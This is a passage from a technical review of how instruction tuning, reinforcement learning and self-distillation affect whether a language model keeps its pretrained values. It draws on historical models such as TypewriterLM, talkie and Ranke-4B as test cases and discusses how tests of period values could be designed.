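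This correlation could have another cause, so Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which perfectly correct pattern of answers was closest to the original network's and trained a network on it with ordinary SFT. This network forgot even less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. So SFT can preserve old skills if the training answers are close to what the original network would have produced anyway.

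Reinforcement learning finds such answers because it is on-policy, meaning that the model trains on text it has just generated. Suppose training keeps only the answers that pass a test $R$, and a share $a$ of them pass. The new distribution is

$$q(y) = \frac{P(y)\,R(y)}{a}, \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,P) = -\ln a$$

This distribution has the smallest KL from $P$ of all the distributions whose answers always pass. If half of $P$'s answers pass, the KL is 0.69 nats. Training on an answer from an outside source can produce a much larger KL. If the model gave that answer a probability of one in a million, learning to give it every time means a KL of 13.8 nats.

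Selection multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, so if 70% of the passing answers support some policy before training, 70% still will afterwards. SFT would replace that 70% with the share of support among the people who wrote the training responses. This is the best theoretical reason to expect on-policy training to preserve stances, but it holds only if the test passes every stance at the same rate.

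In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that on-policy data explains most of the difference. They used Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 assistants with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing GRPO's KL penalty (strength 0.05) had little effect except when Llama models were learning to follow instructions, which is the case closest to instruction tuning. SFT on answers that the starting model had written still caused forgetting, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch reduced it substantially.

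SFT minimises forward KL from the data, which should make a model spread out to cover new answers while keeping old ones. To explain their results, they simulated the model as a single bell curve, and SFT did lose slightly less of the old distribution than reinforcement learning, 0.64 against 0.70. With two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, SFT lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning lost almost nothing, because it could move the second curve and leave the first alone. A language model that can write as many different speakers is more like the second case.

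Neither team measured moral or political stances, though Chen and colleagues included two sets of safety prompts in their tests of forgetting. Safety behavior is closer to a disposition than mathematical skill is. The 71% figure from *RL's Razor* may not apply to values, because a model can reverse a stance with almost no increase in average KL on the new task.

### Planted values lost despite a penalty

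This protection may not be reliable. Seawell and colleagues trained their planted model using GRPO with a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, but its compassion score still fell by about half after training on coding prompts and by more after training on general ones.

The rewards probably explain part of the difference. Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded correct answers, while Seawell and colleagues used reward models trained on human preferences, which may give higher scores to answers that leave the animals out. At the optimum of KL-penalised reinforcement learning, a reward advantage of $\Delta r$ multiplies the odds of an answer by $e^{\Delta r/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, an advantage of 0.3 multiplies the odds by about 20. If 60% of a model's answers about pest control mention the animals' suffering and the reward model scores the other answers 0.3 higher, the share falls to 7%. The effect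 of $\beta$ therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group of answers, which can magnify a small difference in reward.

Seawell and colleagues also don't say which model served as the reference. They had trained the compassion into the model with LoRA, and training software often obtains a reference by switching the LoRA correction off. If the compassion correction hadn't been merged into the model's weights and the software switched it off as well, the penalty would have pulled the model back towards a version without that value. Developers should check that the reference expresses the value they want to keep.

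The evidence on reinforcement learning is mixed. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used the same method on a similar model without greatly reducing its compassion. But training can select against a value that is not part of the reward, as in the ship-dispatch experiment, where picking the cheapest ship was probably easier to learn than following the charter.

### Self-distillation

Self-distillation combines a prompted reference with on-policy training, and needs no reward. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses one model as both student and teacher. The student generates an answer from the question alone. The teacher's prompt contains the question, a sample answer and an instruction to respond in its own way. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every token of the student's answer. Earlier context distillation typically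 used one fixed prompt and trained on text generated by the teacher, while this method uses a separate sample answer for each question and trains on the student's text.

On a task about choosing software tools, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 assistant solved 42% of problems without a sample answer and all of them with one. The model given a sample answer served as the teacher. Its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model after ordinary SFT. Even with this teacher, training the student on the teacher's text worked less well than training it on its own.

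One of their experiments comes close to measuring a disposition. They tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, which reasons at length before it answers, on medical answers that contained no reasoning. Ordinary SFT cut its average output from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. With self-distillation, its output averaged 4,180 tokens and its accuracy rose to 43.7%. The self-distilled model largely kept its habit of reasoning at length, which the data implicitly contradicted, because its teacher had the same habit.

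A moral stance might survive in the same way, unless the sample answer expresses the opposite stance. The teacher can copy an opinion from the sample as easily as a method. Other self-distillation methods give the teacher different information; according to *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), OPSD also shows it the correct answer, while SDPO shows it feedback such as error messages. A fixed prompt about format is safer for preserving values than a sample answer to a contested question.

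By default, Shenfeld and colleagues also let the teacher's weights follow a running average of the student's. If the student's stance drifts, the teacher's will follow, and nothing pulls either of them back. A version meant to preserve pretrained values should keep the teacher frozen:

1. Write several short prompts that make the base model answer questions, with examples on neutral subjects.
2. Collect the base model's prompted answers to a few hundred instructions, remove those that ramble, and tune briefly on the rest without the prompts. Check that the filter removes each stance at about the same rate.
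3. Let the tuned model answer new instructions without a prompt.
4. At each token of its answer, move its probabilities towards those of the frozen base model, which sees one of the prompts as well.

The second step is necessary because an untuned student would mostly produce rambling text, on which even a prompted teacher gives poor guidance. It is uncertain whether the rest would work on a base model. Shenfeld and colleagues started from models that were already assistants, and found it difficult to teach a model a fundamentally different way of writing, such as reasoning step by step. Their method also did worse than SFT at 3 billion parameters, where the model learned too little from the sample answers. It did better than SFT by 4 points at 7 billion and by 7 points at 14 billion.

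Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. Students sometimes used phrases that made sense only for the teacher, such as "Based on the text...", even though they had been given no text. The researchers suppressed these by leaving the first few tokens of each answer out of the loss. That fix would be risky for values, because the first few tokens of an answer often contain the verdict.

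## Historical language models as a test case

Some researchers train models only on text from before a certain year, so that historians and social scientists can question them about the outlook of a period. These models also provide an unusually clean test of instruction tuning. If a model trained only on pre-1913 text shows a modern habit or opinion, either later text leaked into its corpus or tuning introduced it. Tuning could also replace a radical's outlook with that of a bishop from the same decade, which would be harder to detect because the answers would still fit the period.

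### Responses built from period words

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, describe TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters. (They are a different group from the one behind *Two Timescales of Forgetting*.) They trained it on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, almost all of it from books in Harvard's library. In their view, asking a modern model to write old-fashioned responses for the tuning data isn't enough, because its choice of words stays modern even when it mentions no modern fact. They therefore accept a response $y$, based on a source passage $p$, only if

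$$\text{words}(y) \subseteq V(p) \cup A$$

where $V(p)$ is the set of words in the passage and $A$ is a short list of function words, such as "the", "thou" and auxiliary verbs. Any number in the response must also appear in the passage. A program checks every response and discards those that break the rule. It tolerates some changes of word ending and repairs scanning errors, such as a word split across two pages, provided that it can derive the result from the passage.

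This "lexically grounded" tuning keeps out the word "sexism", but a response can still change the passage's meaning. If a passage contains "It is false that women are fit to vote", the response "Women are fit to vote" passes the check. Selection also relied on a modern language model, which ranked the candidate responses by quality and by whether they made sense on their own. If it gave lower scores to offensive opinions, the tuning set would contain milder opinions than the corpus.

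The researchers built a small set of 1,000 single exchanges, modeled on LIMA. Claude Opus wrote instructions to fit the responses, and human reviewers checked them for anachronisms. Another 30 dialogues came from sources such as catechisms, Dickens and parliamentary debates. To build a larger set, the researchers trained the base model on the 1,000 examples in reverse, so it learned to write a question for a given answer. This model then wrote questions for a large stock of grounded responses, and a language model filtered the resulting pairs down to 287,860.

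They tuned the base model separately on each set, using LoRA at rank 64 and the same peak learning rate. The small set ran for 15 epochs, or about 970 steps, and the large set for one epoch, or about 4,500 steps. They also trained in full the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back, so that the model could learn the markers that separate chat turns. Those layers hold $2 \times 32{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \approx 262$ million of the 430 million trained parameters.

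### Surprise at later events

To find out whether a model knows about events after its cutoff, Luo and colleagues took 2,344 descriptions of events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia. They measured how improbable each description and its year were to the model, in bits per byte:

$$\text{BPB} = \frac{-\ln P_\theta(\text{description and year} \mid \text{introduction})}{\ln 2 \times \text{length in bytes}}$$

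The introduction is a question about what the model thinks of the following event, and it does not count towards the score. Dividing by $\ln 2$ converts nats to bits, and dividing by length in bytes makes models that split text into different tokens comparable. An ordinary English letter is one byte.

The base version of TypewriterLM averaged 1.235 bits per byte on events before its cutoff and 1.604 on later ones. Over a 60-letter description, that difference adds up to 22 bits, making the text about 4.6 million times less probable. A modern Llama model showed no such rise around 1913. The cutoff therefore held for the corpus as a whole, but an average over more than a thousand events can hide a few leaks.

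The researchers looked for individual leaks by asking each model about 1,744 of the events. A strict standard required the right year and a correct detail not in the question, while a relaxed standard required only the detail. The table also gives win rates against GPT-1900, another historical model, whose developer tuned it on responses that modern models wrote freely.

| Measure | Base | 1,000 examples | 287,860 examples |
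|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise at events before the cutoff | 1.235 | 1.958 | 1.227 |
| Surprise at events after the cutoff | 1.604 | 2.540 | 1.616 |
| Earlier events recalled, strict | 0.9% | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| Earlier events recalled, relaxed | 6.1% | 20.5% | 20.3% |
| Later events recalled, relaxed | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-1900 | not reported | 46.5% | 42.0% |

Both tuned versions recalled more than the base model. The version tuned on the small set gave slightly better open-ended answers, though 376 prompts are too few to establish the 4.5-point gap. The version tuned on the large set was better at following checkable instructions. On IFEval, it fell significantly behind talkie, a larger historical model, on one of four measures, while the small-set version fell behind on all four.

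The leakage figures correspond to only about five, four and seven events out of 1,168, which is too few to tell which version leaks least. The small set clearly preserved less on surprise, making earlier events 59% more surprising than they were to the base model, while the large set changed the figure by less than 1%. Surprise at later events rose in the same proportion, so the small set had made the model worse at predicting descriptions of events from any period rather than teaching it about the future.

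Repetition is the most likely cause. The small-set model trained on each example 15 times, and LIMA also reports that its model got worse at predicting held-out text over many epochs. However, the two TypewriterLM runs also differ in batch size and in who wrote the questions. Testing the small-set model after each epoch would show whether repetition was the cause. In any case, using few examples does not by itself make tuning light.

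Tuning can also reveal that text from after the cutoff date leaked into the pretraining data. After training on the large set, TypewriterLM correctly dated the founding of the International Labour Organization to 1919. The researchers have not traced the source of that fact, but they traced a similar one, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918, to a serial about mineral resources. The library had catalogued the whole series under its first year, 1882, so later volumes passed the date filter. Such volumes can bring in later attitudes along with later facts. A base model may have absorbed both but answer questions too poorly to reveal them.

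Measuring a model's surprise at events cannot detect a change in its values, because the test text contains a fact and a date but no stance. An assistant could learn a modern view of marriage from training responses that mention nothing after 1913, and its surprise at the moon landing would stay the same. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that social values from after 1913 may have entered their model unnoticed, since finding them would require eliciting and judging specific answers.

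### talkie and its modern judge

The developers of talkie accepted more modern influence to make the model better at conversation. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. The developers first tuned it on instruction-response pairs extracted from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias.

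These sources keep out modern opinions, but they don't represent the whole corpus. An etiquette manual describes how respectable people behave, so an assistant tuned on many such passages will probably sound more like an adviser to polite society than a witness in a police court, even though the pretraining text also includes case law.

In the second stage, talkie answered synthetic prompts, such as requests to summarise a document, and the developers used Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgements of the answers for DPO. Claude's average rating of talkie's instruction following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 on held-out prompts. Because Claude's judgements were also the training signal, part of the rise may reflect Claude's preferences rather than better instruction following. The developers then tuned talkie again on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6.

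All the answers in the second stage were talkie's own, so Claude could influence talkie only by choosing between them, but those choices can still change a stance. Suppose 80% of talkie's answers to some question express the usual view of its period. Claude compares the answers in random pairs and, when two disagree, picks the more modern one 70% of the time. If each round of training makes talkie's answers match the mix of chosen ones, the share expressing the period view falls to 74% after one round and 37% after five.

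Levine and colleagues do not report whether anything like this happened to talkie's opinions, but they did see it in the format of its answers. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters answered in lists after this training. They write that feedback from a modern model inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic, and they hope to use historical base models as judges instead. A historical judge would remove this source of modern preferences, but it could still move talkie towards one period outlook over others.

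In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how well talkie fits writing from 1831 to 1930, before and after tuning. Their benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 texts. For each question, they compared the probability of the answer in the historical text with the probabilities of several wrong or anachronistic alternatives. The table shows how often the historical answer was the most probable. The "web twin" is a model that talkie's developers trained on modern web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation as talkie.

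| Type of question | talkie, base | talkie, tuned | Web twin, base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5% | 37.4% | 18.2% |
| Writing a passage to fit a context | 24.9% | 23.8% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and inference | 44.0% | 25.1% | 34.1% |

Tuning reduced talkie's large lead over the web twin by one or two points on the first two types. On knowledge and inference, talkie fell below the twin. But when the models wrote their own answers to the same kind of question, talkie's score rose slightly with tuning, from 20.3 to 22.6. In Luo and colleagues' test, its strict recall of events before 1931 rose from 2.9% to 34.5%. Tuning may have made talkie less likely to give a fact in the textbook's words but much more likely to answer at all.

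The tuned version also matched the requested decade better when it wrote freely, as its average error in apparent date fell from about 30 years to 13. A classifier that separates real historical prose from machine-written text scored the two versions almost equally, at 32.6 and 32.1 out of 100. By these measures, the modern judge did little damage to talkie's period style, but style and fit with historical passages are indirect evidence about values.

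Large modern models imitate the past better than talkie does. GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 for writing passages and dialogue to fit a historical context, against 32.9 for the tuned talkie. Underwood and colleagues suggest that convincing historical chatbots may come from models that can reflect on the past rather than from models with no information about the present. But a historian studying a corpus needs probabilities that reflect how common different views were, as well as a plausible answer, and GPT-6 Astra's imitation draws on later writing about the period.

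Levine and colleagues had hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026, but Underwood and colleagues still tested the 13-billion-parameter version in September.

### Ranke-4B's stated aim

The makers of Ranke-4B set out more directly to preserve values. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth write in *History LLMs* that they pretrain and fine-tune their models only on texts from before each cutoff date. They call their approach "uncontaminated bootstrapping" and want to minimise interference with the normative judgements a model acquires in pretraining, according to SourcePulse's *history-llms by DGoettlich*, a summary of the project's documentation.

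In *History LLMs*, an online discussion started by iamwil (2025), Göttlich also explained how the team guards against leaks. The team drops documents if their source is unsure of the date, and uses the latest date when several are possible. Using the latest date could catch serials like the one that leaked into TypewriterLM, if the catalogue lists their later years. During training, the team also checks that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not from after it.

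Göttlich and colleagues write that historical language models reproduce the normative judgements of a period more reliably than prompted modern models do. They give no measurements to support this and leave the full training details for later publication. Even if the claim is right, it compares historical models with modern ones and does not show how much of the base model's outlook survives fine-tuning.

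### What a test of period values would need

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing talkie's values. They turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences, including one about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can already support the household. They had talkie complete each sentence 25 times, each time with a one-word verdict and a reason.

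Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls. Talkie's usual verdict matched the poll majority on five of them, but tossing a coin would give at least five matches 36% of the time. The polls all date from 1936 or later, so none of them covers talkie's own period. The paper describes the model as instruction-tuned in one place and as having no instruction tuning in another, which makes the results hard to use as evidence about either version.

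Agreement with a poll doesn't measure whether a model's pretrained values survived instruction tuning. Published books and newspapers overrepresent educated and well-connected people, so a model could perfectly preserve the values in its corpus and still disagree with the public of 1930. To test survival, researchers should compare the tuned model with its own base model.

They also need a control, and talkie's web twin could serve as one. Researchers could give the twin the same tuning and calculate retention for values that nobody planted. Suppose the historical base model disapproves of the married woman's job in 70% of its answers and the twin in 20%. If tuning changes these figures to 45% and 15%, the gap shrinks from 50 points to 30, and retention is 60%. The gap could also shrink because the twin's figure rises, if etiquette manuals made it more old-fashioned.

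The wording of the questions and answers needs as much care as the control. When Luo and colleagues rewrote a common-sense test in 1800s prose, TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36% to 40%, while a modern Qwen3 model's fell from 66% to 54%. Comparing an old opinion in old prose with a modern opinion in modern prose would therefore partly measure style. Both opinions should come from documents of the period that the researchers kept out of training.

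*Chronologic* includes a question about whether Thomas Macaulay was central to Western education in India. The reference answer comes from an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, who gives much of the credit to Indians. One of the alternative answers, from a colonial commission's 1882 report, credits Macaulay. The benchmark names the author whose view the model should represent. A test of whether pretrained values survive would also ask the question without naming an author, to find out which view the assistant takes by default and whether tuning has changed it.

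Grading free answers would be difficult even for experts. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked three specialists whether model-written passages were plausible for 1914. After practice and discussion, the specialists agreed 79% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance, and they often had to look things up before deciding. Judging whether an answer supports or opposes something is easier than judging whether it belongs to 1914, so a test of values should ask graders only for the stance and use the base model and the documents for the comparison with the period.
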